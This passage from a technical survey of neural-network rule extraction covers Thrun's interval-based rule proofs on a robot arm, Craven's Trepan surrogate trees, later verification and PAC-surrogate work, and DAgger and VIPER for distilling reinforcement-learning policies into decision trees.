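The rules to be checked can also come from outside the network. Thrun suggested growing an ordinary decision tree from the training data and using validity interval analysis to check which of its rules are also true of the network. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik similarly proposed generating rules and testing them in separate steps. Their program builds candidate rules from examples that the network has classified, then passes them to a test, which can be Thrun's procedure. The program needed about a tenth as many operations as an exhaustive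 search, but they compared the two only on networks without hidden units.

### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a robot arm with five joints that stands on a table. Part of its reach is below the table top, so some combinations of joint angles would drive the arm into the table and damage it. Thrun trained a network with five hidden units on 8,192 examples to predict, from the joint angles, the position of the arm's tip and the angle of its hand to the table. He wanted to find rules for which joint angles are SAFE (the tip is at or above the table) and which are UNSAFE.

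Unit-by-unit extraction is hard here because the inputs and outputs are continuous and the hidden units have no separate meanings. Thrun's program picked joint angles at random until it found a combination that no earlier rule covered, grew a rule from that point, and repeated the process.

| Rules extracted | Average share of the space covered by one rule | Share covered by all of them together |
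|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Some of the rules are simple. One started from a pose with joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°. It began with an upper and a lower limit for each of the five joints, and the program removed eight of these ten limits, leaving "if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, then SAFE". The rule applies whatever the angles of the other three joints, and it covers 17.1% of all possible joint positions.

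Such general rules came from poses well away from the table. Near the table top the rules became small and specific, and the last 9,000 rules together added only 22.8 percentage points of coverage. The rules also overlap a great deal. If the 10,000 rules cover an average of 0.335% each and 84.4% together, each covered pose falls under about 40 rules on average. A reader would not need all 10,000, but Thrun does not report how many would remain without the redundant ones.

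The paper's text contradicts its table. According to the text, an average of 11 rules is enough to cover more than half of the space, but in the table ten rules cover 30.2% and a hundred cover only 47.8%. The paper also describes the network as having four inputs, which is probably a misprint, since the arm has five joints and each rule began with ten limits. Neither problem changes the main pattern, in which a few rules cover a large part of the space and thousands more still do not cover all of it.

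A proof shows that a rule holds for the network, but the network may model the arm inaccurately. If the network overestimates the height of the tip in some pose, a correctly proved rule can label that pose SAFE even if it is unsafe. Thrun describes the network as a considerably accurate model of the arm but gives no error figure, so the rules alone would not be enough to protect the robot.

Thrun mentions a better outcome on the MONK's problems, three small artificial classification tasks that researchers used to compare learning programs. His program analysed networks whose weights had already been published and recovered compact versions of the concepts they had been trained on. This confirms that the method can find a short description when one exists, but the tasks are very favourable to it because their data come from short rules over a few discrete inputs.

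### True rules that the test misses

Any rule that validity interval analysis proves is true, but a rule it fails to prove may still be true. Thrun explains that the narrowing is overly cautious because linear programming treats each layer of weights separately. Craven makes the same point, writing that the method, like Gallant's, assumes that the hidden units in a layer act independently.

A small change to the mirrored network shows how much this can matter. The changed network has a second copy of each hidden unit, so two units compute s(10x − 5) and two compute s(5 − 10x), and its cut-off is 1.8 instead of 0.9. It gives the same answer as the original for every input. The four activations always add up to 2, so "always C" is still true.

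But the proof now fails on the first pass. To rule out a high value for one unit, the program sets the other three to their lowest values, about 0.007 each. That still allows an activation of up to 1.78, and since no unit can exceed 1 anyway, none of the intervals changes. In the original network, the one other unit was at its lowest when the first was at its highest. Here the program also sets the unit's identical copy low while the unit itself is high, which never happens.

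Splitting avoids the problem, and the 25 intervals of width 0.04 that worked for Gallant's test also work here. But splitting produces more rules for the same simple behaviour, so a large number of proved rules does not necessarily mean that the network's behaviour is complicated. Some of the 10,000 rules for the robot arm may be there because the boundary is curved, and others because the test could not confirm a larger box, but Thrun's results do not distinguish between these two causes.

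Some incompleteness is unavoidable in any quick test. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that deciding whether a rule holds is in most cases co-NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. For forward tests like Gallant's, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that even a network that classifies just three points always has some true property that interval calculations cannot confirm. Training a different network to do the same job therefore cannot completely remove the incompleteness.

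Thrun listed several limits of his method. One is speed, since a network with five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs takes 38 linear programs per pass, each proof can take several passes, and growing a single rule takes many proofs. Still, he reported that the procedure settled reasonably fast in all his experiments, including some with larger networks. Another limit is that the rules' conditions have to be linear. He also considered replacing linear programming with a method that handles several layers at once, which could confirm more general rules. But the efficient methods of this kind might also accept rules that do not describe the network accurately, so an accepted rule would no longer be guaranteed to hold. He also doubted that compact rules suit complex networks at all.

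### Why surveys call it pedagogical

Zilke, like Iqbal, classifies Thrun's method as pedagogical, although every step requires the network's weights. The classification makes more sense if it refers to the rules, which involve only inputs and outputs, like those from a method that treats the network as a black box. Craven avoids the difficulty by calling the method "global", a label that describes only the rules.

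A method that only needs the network's answers works for any classifier, including a group of networks that vote or a system that someone else runs. Thrun's method needs all of the network's weights, and activation functions that it can invert, but it can prove that a rule holds even for inputs that nobody has tried.

### Later work with intervals and regions

Boxes fit a slanted or curved boundary badly, and much of the later work on extraction replaced them or looked for ways to find them with less computation. Maire's method, described in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (1999), starts with the outputs that count as class C and works back, layer by layer, to the inputs that lead to them. It describes each region with polyhedra, shapes with flat faces at any angle, instead of boxes. This allows the rules to match the network as closely as one likes, but makes them harder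 to read, because each slanted face is a condition on a weighted sum of inputs. "The second joint is at most 90.5°" is easier to use than a limit on 0.46 times one angle minus 0.32 times another.

Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (2003), returned to boxes and forward intervals like Gallant's. Each rule grows from a point, as in Thrun's experiment, but by calculation instead of trial and error. They set a target range for each output, such as 0.5 to 1 for the chosen class and 0 to 0.5 for the others. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, then adjusts the ends of the input intervals until the output ranges approach the targets. The resulting box is a valid rule if its output ranges lie inside the target ranges. They cite Thrun among earlier extraction methods, but say they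 based their own on Linden and Kindermann's technique for inverting networks.

To cover the whole input space, the program checks a grid of evenly spaced points and grows a new rule from any point that no rule covers yet. The number of points increases exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.2 gives 46,656 points for six inputs. The researchers therefore tested the program only on problems with six inputs or fewer, training ten networks for each problem.

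| Problem | Average rules, spacing 0.2 | Share of space covered | Average rules, spacing 0.13 | Share of space covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 331 | 65.6% | 746 | 73.8% |
| Liver disorders | 6,357 | 92.6% | 19,290 | 85.1% |
| MONK's 1 | 8,900 | 81.1% | 47,211 | 81.3% |
| MONK's 2 | 7,288 | 93.2% | 12,943 | 82.7% |

These are long lists for small problems, and on two of the four the finer grid produced more rules but lower coverage, which the paper does not explain. The researchers were more encouraged by their best cases. For one liver-disorder network and one MONK's 2 network, 64 rules covered the entire space, and with the finer grid a single rule covered almost 90%. But a true rule can cover 90% of the space only if the network gives the same answer throughout that 90%, so these networks were probably very easy to describe. Volume is also a poor measure on the MONK's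 problems, because the inputs are discrete and most points in the continuous space between them correspond to no possible case. Thrun's compact results on the same family of problems suggest that the method, rather than the task, produces the long lists.

Researchers who verify networks prove that a network never gives an output it should not, and today they use much the same techniques. They usually start with a property to prove, such as "the score of this job is always lower than that one", so they don't need to search for rules, but the proof itself can be very similar. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked networks that decide which job a computer cluster runs next. Once unrolled, these networks have more than 100 layers, and intervals propagated only forward through them become too loose to prove anything.

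Their program therefore adds the opposite of the desired property as a constraint on the output and works backward, using two linear programs per unit to tighten that unit's limits. It then alternates between forward and backward passes. In a small example, the unwanted output would require one hidden unit to be at −1.5 or lower, but the allowed inputs never take it below −0.1. The two ranges do not overlap, so the property holds by essentially the same proof by contradiction that Thrun used.

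In one example from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), repeated tightening made the limits on the hidden units about a hundred times tighter and shrank the estimated input region by a factor of about ten thousand. Repetition helps because, once the output is constrained, the limits on an early layer depend on those of later layers, so a single forward pass cannot give the best result. *BernBRS* (2026) also works from a target output back to the inputs. It combines sloping upper and lower bounds across the layers, which preserves some of the dependence between units that Thrun's method loses by giving each unit a separate interval.

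Later work seems to have rediscovered some of this. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) dates the first use of interval arithmetic in the field to papers from 2018, about 25 years after Gallant and Thrun. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes that the earlier work it lists on tightening limits in ReLU networks left out constraints on the output, which were central to Thrun's proofs.

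Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, credit Thrun with applying forward-backward contraction, a known technique for narrowing intervals, to neural networks, and Maire with the backward calculation on polyhedra. They add that several recent papers on backward analysis of networks that control machines seem to have been written without knowledge of either's work. They suggest that Maire's line of work was neglected partly because networks at the time used sigmoids, for which the polyhedra are only approximate. The calculation is exact for ReLU units, whose activation function consists of two straight pieces.

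Forets and Schilling trained a small ReLU network to compute x²/20 from samples between −20 and 20. They calculated that no input gives an output of zero or less, which proves that the network never produces a negative number. They also asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far outside anything in the training data. The correct answer is two intervals, from about 44.7 to 45.8 and from about −45.8 to −44.7. The network's intervals were 68.5 to 71.5 and −80.9 to −77.4, so there was correctly one on each side of zero, but both were in the wrong place. Testing on held-out samples from the training range would not have shown this. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, however, because the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of units. When Forets and Schilling used intervals instead of polyhedra for another small network, the calculation ran about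 100 times faster but gave a coarser answer.

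## Approximating a network with a tree learned from its answers

Craven and Shavlik gave up proving that their description matched the network so that it could be short enough to read. Craven conjectured that for many real problems, no description of the network is both concise and exact. If so, a short tree that agrees with the network on most of the inputs it is likely to receive is more useful than thousands of exact rules.

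Craven and Shavlik therefore treated extraction as a learning problem. A tree-learning program normally needs cases with known correct answers. Here the "correct" answer is whatever the network gives, so the program can invent a new case at any time and run the network to label it. Their program, Trepan, uses the network only as a source of answers, called an oracle, and never reads its weights.

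A DNA sequence of 57 nucleotides can take 4⁵⁷ forms, or about 2 × 10³⁴. Trepan cannot label them all, so it has to select which ones to label.

Craven preferred a tree to a list of rules because a tree gives an answer for every input. Thrun's search had to keep looking for joint angles that no rule covered yet, and these gaps get harder to find as the list grows. A tree can still give poor answers for some inputs, but those inputs are easier to find than gaps.

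### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan first replaces the labels of the training cases with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives the most common answer. Trepan then repeatedly picks a leaf, turns it into a test and adds a new leaf for each outcome.

Ordinary tree-learning programs have less data to work with after each split. If 303 heart patients are divided evenly by every test, each node has only nine or ten patients after five tests, too few to choose a sixth test reliably. Trepan adds invented cases at each node until the node has a set minimum number, which was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments and 10,000 in Craven's thesis.

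The invented cases should look like real ones and must satisfy every test on the path to the node. Trepan estimates each feature's distribution in the training data, using frequencies for discrete features and a smoothed curve for continuous ones. It then draws a value for each feature separately, from the part of its distribution that the path allows.

M-of-N tests make this harder, because an input can satisfy them in several ways. In Craven's example, an input reaches a node only if x1 is above 0.4 and at least one of two conditions holds: x1 is below 0.6, or x2 is true. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 is true half the time. Given that x1 is above 0.4, the first condition has a probability of 1/3 and the second 1/2. Trepan picks one of them to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and draws everything else at random. If it picks the second, it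 sets x2 to true and might draw 0.65 for x1.

This method samples from a distribution that is close to the correct one for the node but not identical to it, although the thesis presents it as correct. Both conditions hold in 40% of the cases drawn this way, but in 25% of the inputs that would reach the node naturally.

To decide which leaf to expand next, Trepan gives each leaf n a score:

score(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

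Here reach(n) is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the leaf's answer matches the network's. Take a tree with three leaves:

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Trepan expands leaf B, although C has the lowest fidelity, because more inputs reach B. Each leaf's score is the share of all inputs that reach that leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. The three scores add up to 0.13, so the tree's fidelity is 87%, and eliminating the disagreements at B would raise it to 93%.

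Next, Trepan chooses a test for the selected leaf. It finds the single condition that most reduces entropy, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N test. Each step adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. In the five-input network, suppose the tree has already tested x1 and Trepan is extending the branch where x1 is true. The network outputs 1 for half the inputs there, so the entropy is 1 bit. Testing x2 reduces it by 0.19 bits. Testing "at least 2 of x2 and x3" reduces it by 0.31 bits, and "at least 2 of x2, x3 and not x5" reduces it to zero. The finished tree has two tests, while a tree with single-feature tests needed six.

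A search this flexible can fit chance patterns in the sample, so Trepan accepts an extension only if a statistical test shows that it divides the cases in a significantly different way.

A node stays a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same answer throughout it. Trepan keeps drawing inputs until it sees two different answers or enough identical ones. It needs z²(1 − ε)/ε identical answers, where ε is the share of exceptions allowed and z depends on the confidence required. The 1995 experiments used ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, so z is about 1.645 and Trepan needs 52 identical answers.

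The user also sets a limit on the number of internal nodes. The tree grows by one test at a time, so each run produces a series of increasingly large trees. In the thesis, Trepan returns the tree with the highest fidelity on cases held back for this purpose. Finally, if all the leaves of a subtree give the same answer, Trepan merges them into one leaf.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan in 1995 on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. They compared it with two programs that learn trees directly from the data. C4.5, then a standard choice, tests one feature at a time, and ID2-of-3 uses M-of-N tests. Trepan's trees could have at most 15 internal nodes.

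| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Trepan accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Trepan fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on all four problems, and the difference was significant on all but promoters. They also had the fewest internal nodes, though M-of-N tests make each node slower to read.

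| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan nodes | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| C4.5 nodes | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| ID2-of-3 nodes | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| Trepan feature references | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
| C4.5 feature references | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| ID2-of-3 feature references | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |

Craven chose problems on which networks beat ordinary trees, since otherwise there is little reason to extract a tree from the network. The results therefore show that an extracted tree can keep part of a network's advantage, but not how often networks have that advantage.

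The same figures can be used to estimate how many of the networks' mistakes the trees reproduced. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of sequences, but the tree's accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower. There are two classes, so whenever they disagreed, one of them was right. That must have been the network on about 8.7% of all sequences and the tree on about 5.6%. Since the network was wrong on 9.4% of sequences, the tree repeated only about 40% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules were even worse at reproducing a network's mistakes.

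In the thesis, Craven raised the size limit to 31 nodes and added two problems. One was diagnosing faults in telephone lines, which used a group of 20 networks that voted, with 10,839 weights and biases on average. No unit-by-unit method of the time could have handled such a group. Trepan's trees had 9.5 internal nodes and 89.3% fidelity. They were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the networks and less than 61% for trees learned from the data.

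The other was NETtalk, the pronunciation task, on which Trepan scored 83.9% and an improved ID2-of-3 scored 85.3%. Craven attributes most of this difference to the size limit. The ID2-of-3 trees had 137 internal nodes on average, and Trepan's had 26.

### Which inputs to sample

To find out which parts of Trepan matter, Craven removed them one at a time and measured fidelity on the six problems. When he drew inputs evenly from the whole input space instead of from a model of the data, fidelity fell considerably on three problems: heart disease, NETtalk and, most of all, telephone faults. Trepan then used its limited number of tests on regions where real cases rarely occur.

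When he used only the training cases with the network's labels, and no invented inputs, the trees became clearly worse for heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. It made little difference for voting and for protein coding, which already had 20,000 cases.

On the telephone problem, by contrast, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% without invented inputs. Craven's explanation is that many of the problem's features depend on one another, while Trepan draws each feature separately. For example, if half the patients in a medical problem are men and a tenth of all patients are pregnant, drawing the two features separately makes 5% of the invented patients pregnant men. The network was never trained on such patients, so its answers for them are meaningless, but the tree still has to fit them. Trepan can re-estimate the distributions at individual nodes, which should capture some of these dependencies,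 but this made almost no difference on any of the six problems.

Growing the tree one whole level at a time gave about the same fidelity as using the rule for choosing the next leaf, so the rule's main benefit is finer control over the tree's size. M-of-N tests had a larger effect on fidelity. On the promoters dataset, a single M-of-N test gave higher fidelity than much larger trees of single-feature tests.

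### The elevator network

Craven also extracted a tree from a reinforcement-learning network, more than twenty years before such trees became common. Crites and Barto had trained the network to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building and had not designed it for extraction. It had outperformed the best hand-designed control methods.

The network has 47 input units, 20 hidden units and two outputs. Its inputs include which call buttons people have pressed and how long ago, the car's position and direction, and the positions of the other cars. It has no information about how many people are waiting on each floor. The two outputs estimate the Q-values of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and the car takes the action with the higher value. The penalty at each moment is the sum of the passengers' squared waiting times, so one very long wait counts for more than several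 short ones. Training took 60,000 hours of simulated time.

Craven ran the trained network for 30 simulated hours in which all passengers were travelling down, and recorded 16,623 decisions. He treated these as an ordinary classification problem with two classes, "stop" and "continue", and gave them to Trepan. The resulting tree has four internal nodes and 14 feature references.

Only one of the tree's five leaves is "stop". To reach it, a car must not be on its way up to any floor from 2 to 9 or at the highest floor with someone waiting, and no other car can be at or near the top floor. At least one of four further conditions must also hold, such as someone having waited longer than a certain time on floor 2 or floor 9.

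Three more 30-hour runs of the network provided the test data:

| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down, with twice as much up | 91.9% |

Trepan built the tree using only the first kind of traffic, but the tree still matched the network well when conditions changed. The percentages are hard to judge, however, because Craven does not report how often the network chose each action. If the network chose "continue" 85% of the time, a tree that always chose "continue" would have 85% fidelity.

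Craven plotted the Q-values of stopping and continuing for a random sample of the down-only test decisions, separating those where the tree agreed with the network from those where it did not. The disagreements clustered tightly around the line where the two values are equal. When one action was clearly better, the tree nearly always chose it.

Fidelity of about 90% therefore makes the tree look worse than it is. By the network's estimates, most of the tree's disagreements with it would barely affect passengers. In the Pong example, by contrast, 99% fidelity made a losing tree look good. Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", for decisions where the two values are close. VIPER later took the difference in Q-values into account when training the tree.

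The study does not show that the tree could run the elevators. Craven measured agreement in situations that arose while the network was controlling them, but other situations would arise if the tree made different decisions. He did not report waiting times with the tree in control.

### Predicting the exchange rate

The same problem with fidelity arises with a second network that Craven had not trained. Weigend and colleagues built it to predict changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark from 69 features. Craven extracted a tree that predicts only whether the rate will rise or fall the next day. It has five internal nodes, while the tree that C4.5 learned directly from the data has 103.

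The tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of the 216 test days, and its first test alone gave nearly the same agreement. But the tree's predictions were right on 60.6% of days and the network's on 61.6%, a difference of about two days. C4.5's predictions were right on 52.8%, the same as predicting that the rate would move in the same direction as the day before.

Craven then simulated trading on the predictions. The tree's running profit closely followed the network's, and both ended about ten percentage points ahead of the best tree learned from the data. He explained that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so a tiny difference could reverse the predicted direction. The tree missed many of these small changes but captured the large predicted movements, which matter most for profit. With only 216 test days, none of the differences in accuracy was significant at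 the 5% level, so the similar profits are suggestive at best.

### Inputs that nobody sampled

Agreement on a sample does not prove that a tree will match the network on any particular input outside that sample. The tree can match the network on a million inputs and differ on the next one, whereas a sound rule agrees with the network on every input it covers.

A random sample of inputs can give a lower bound on a tree's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. Suppose a finished tree matches the network on 300 new inputs drawn at random. If its fidelity were below 99%, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So one can be 95% confident that fidelity is at least 99%, however complicated the network is.

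The calculation changes if the program chose the tree because it fitted those same inputs. With billions of possible trees, some bad ones will fit a small sample by luck. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, worked out how large the sample has to be. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their result guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that a tree that disagrees with the network on at most k of m random inputs has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε, provided that m ≥ k/ε and

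m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| × (k + 1) × ε¹⁻ᵏ / δ) + k] + k

where |H| is the number of trees the program could have produced. For trees with three tests on 22 yes-or-no features, they take |H| to be 3²², or about 31 billion. To guarantee 80% fidelity with 90% confidence and no disagreements in the sample, the formula requires 124 inputs. (The textbook bound gives 133. The proof introduces an extra factor of ε in a step that fails when k is zero, but here the difference is small.) The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees, which is why 124 inputs are enough to rule out bad luck among 31 billion.

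Ozaki and colleagues applied this to four language models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word. They used sentences of the form "[blank] was born in this period in this place and is a nurse", and recorded whether the model ranked "she" or "he" higher. Occupation mattered most in the extracted trees, and the most common rule was that "nurse" leads to "she". The experiment shows little benefit from the guarantee, though, because only 360 such sentences exist. For trees with 18 tests and 15 permitted disagreements, the formula requires 546 inputs, so running the model on all 360 sentences would take less work and give the exact fidelity.

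Trepan doesn't have this guarantee because, as Ozaki and colleagues point out, it draws extra inputs for each path, which changes the distribution that the theorem relies on. Craven had raised a related difficulty in 1996, that the sample has to come from the real distribution of cases, which Trepan only estimates. He noted that the cases don't need labels, because the network supplies them, so plain patient records or unclassified DNA would do. For the elevators, a simulator can produce as many realistic cases as needed.

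Even a valid guarantee does not cover rare inputs. If the tree and the network differ on one input in 10,000, a sample of 300 will miss the difference 97% of the time. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned about heart disease may accept this, but it is not enough for someone who has to show that an elevator door never opens between floors.

A copy can be certified as exact when the original model is itself made of trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs a decision tree or a random forest (a group of trees that vote) from queries alone and certifies that the copy gives the same answer on every input. This works because such models have a finite number of straight-edged regions to find, but it can still take a lot of computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by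 Vidal and Schiffer that even deciding whether one tree is equivalent to a group of trees is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### Surrogate trees since Trepan

Researchers now use the term "surrogate" for a simple model fitted to a complex model's answers. The basic method has changed little, and some later work extends Trepan directly. For example, *X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) adapts Trepan to networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

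Other work improves the choice of inputs or tests. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) also generates new inputs while the tree grows, and reports higher fidelity than two older tree-learning methods at every tree size tested. This was partly because its larger trees overfit less, which fits Craven's finding that trees built without new inputs often got worse as they grew.

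Trepan chooses one test at a time and never revises it, so a better tree of the same size may exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that programs that search for the best tree of a given size can also search for the best surrogate, if the network's answers replace the true labels. This would give the highest fidelity that a tree of that size can reach on the sample. How well the tree agrees with the network on other inputs would still depend on the choice of sample.

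A single fidelity figure can also hide large differences between parts of the tree. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for answering questions about a model's decisions by reasoning over a tree, gives a separate fidelity estimate for each leaf, so a user can see which rules to trust. It still relies on the tree having high fidelity overall, because its conclusions are about the tree and apply to the network only where the two agree.

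That assumption becomes less safe as networks get deeper. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested surrogates that describe a network only near one input, which should be easier than describing all of it. On five datasets, the fidelity of ordinary trees fell sharply as the researchers added hidden layers, because straight cuts along one feature at a time fit curved boundaries badly. Trees with gradual splits kept much higher fidelity, but a gradual split sends each input partly down both branches, so the explanation is no longer a single path of yes-or-no tests. Even a surrogate with high fidelity may not show why the network made its predictions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models, found that two models can make matching predictions even when different parts of the input mattered to each.

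Language models can now write surrogates. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write them for 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra could run each model on any patients it made up, but had no access to the weights. Its surrogates were sums of simple terms instead of trees. They reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a standard statistical surrogate. They were least accurate for neural networks, at 94.1%.

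Liu and Yang had also planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, without being told that any existed. This is much better evidence that queries can uncover a model's mistakes than a fidelity score is, although the underestimated groups each made up 6% to 13% of patients, so this result does not cover rare errors. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. Its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about three times as many as the statistical one, so some of their extra fidelity probably came from added terms that make them harder to read.

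## Replacing a reinforcement-learning network with a decision tree

Craven extracted a tree to explain the elevator network, which stayed in control of the cars. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama proposed putting the tree in control instead. The network is only a teacher, or oracle, and is no longer needed once the tree has learned to act well. They wanted to prove properties of the controller and expected this to be easier with a tree.

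Bastani and colleagues extract the tree from a trained network instead of training it directly because, they argue, trees can represent very complex policies but are hard to train. They cite earlier work on classifiers suggesting that deep networks do better than simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If the same is true of policies, there may be a good tree that learning from rewards would not find, and the network's decisions can guide the search for it.

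### Why recorded decisions are not enough

The simplest way to copy a policy is to run the network, record each state with the action it chose, and fit a tree to the recordings. This method, called behavior cloning, treats control as an ordinary classification problem, so it ignores the effect of each action on the next state.

Suppose a tree picks the wrong action in 0.1% of the states the network visits, and the task lasts 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later states, we would expect 0.1 mistakes per run. But a mistake can take the tree into a state the network never visited, so the recordings don't include the right action there. In the worst case, every later action is also wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then results in 100 wrong actions, and one at step 50 results in 51. The expected total is about 4.9 per run, nearly fifty times as many.

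Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general limit on the extra loss from using a copy instead of the oracle. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a copy with error rate ε on the oracle's states can incur up to T²ε more loss than the oracle over T steps. In this example the limit is 10. They point out that on some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of T, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra loss.

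More recordings may not help. Ross and colleagues used laps driven by a person to train a simple controller to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained little about how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the oracle was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the copy, which often ended up pressed against one, had no examples of how to get out.

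Rules can closely match a network on recorded states and still fail when they control the system. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* copied a network that lands a simulated spacecraft into lists of if-then rules. Lists with finer rules agreed with the network on more of the states it had visited. But every list crashed the lander, with average scores between −467 and −240, while the network scored 221.

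### DAgger

Ross and colleagues solved this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It has four steps:

1. Run the oracle, record its states and actions, and fit a first policy to them.
2. Run the new policy, and ask the oracle which action it would have taken in each state that the policy reached.
3. Add these cases to all the earlier ones and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the policy that does best.

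The important change is in step 2, where the copy chooses the actions but the oracle supplies the labels. If the copy tends to drift to the edge of the track, the next round of data contains many states near the edge, each labeled with the correct way to steer back.

In the kart game, a policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 one-lap rounds, while one trained with an earlier iterative method still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's policies got about 3,000 units into levels about 4,250 units long, farther than those of any other method tested. On the spacecraft task, DAgger raised the score of the finest rule list to 155, which no longer indicates a crash but is still below the network's 221.

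A trained network is a convenient oracle for this because it can label any state immediately, whereas a person would have to say how they would have steered in thousands of situations that the copy got into. Trepan also used the network as an oracle, but some of the inputs it generated were impossible. DAgger uses states that the copy actually reached. However, this requires running the early, bad copies, so in practice the method needs a simulator or a system that can safely fail.

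### VIPER, line by line

Like plain fidelity, DAgger counts every mistake equally. Bastani and colleagues instead used the oracle's Q-function to weight each state by how much a wrong action could cost there. They call the general method Q-DAgger, and the version that produces decision trees VIPER:

```
data = empty
policy = oracle
repeat N times:
    run policy for M episodes
    label each state reached with the oracle's action
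    add these cases to data
    sample = cases drawn from data in proportion to weight(s)
    policy = CART tree fitted to sample
return the best of the N trees
```

The weight of a state s is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

weight(s) = Q(s, oracle's action) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

The program runs the network in the first round and the latest tree in every later round. It labels every state with the oracle's action, even if the tree acted differently there. It also keeps all earlier cases, so that a new tree does not get worse in situations that an earlier one handled well. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 games each.

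The program then draws a new sample from the collected data, choosing states in proportion to their weights. In the earlier Pong example, the weight is 0.62 − 0.61 = 0.01 with the ball at the far end and 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 with the ball about to pass the paddle, so the program is 170 times as likely to draw the second state as the first. It fits a tree to this sample with CART, a standard tree-learning program that, like Trepan, picks one test at a time. On average, resampling has the same effect as multiplying each error by its weight, and it requires no changes to CART.

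The last line is necessary because later trees are not always better. The program compares all N trees and returns the best one.

The weight is calculated as if every wrong action were the worst one. If three actions have Q-values of 0.9, 0.88 and −0.8, the state gets a weight of 1.7, even if the tree only ever confuses the first two, which lowers the Q-value by 0.02. The exact reduction depends on which action the tree takes, which is unknown until the tree has been fitted.

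Some networks have no Q-function and only give each action a probability. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of the Q-value. The substitution is based on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its Q-value. The logarithm therefore equals the Q-value minus a constant that is the same for every action in a given state, and this constant cancels when one Q-value is subtracted from another to get the weight. For two actions with probabilities of 55% and 45%, the weight is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2, compared with 4.6 for probabilities of 99% and 1%.

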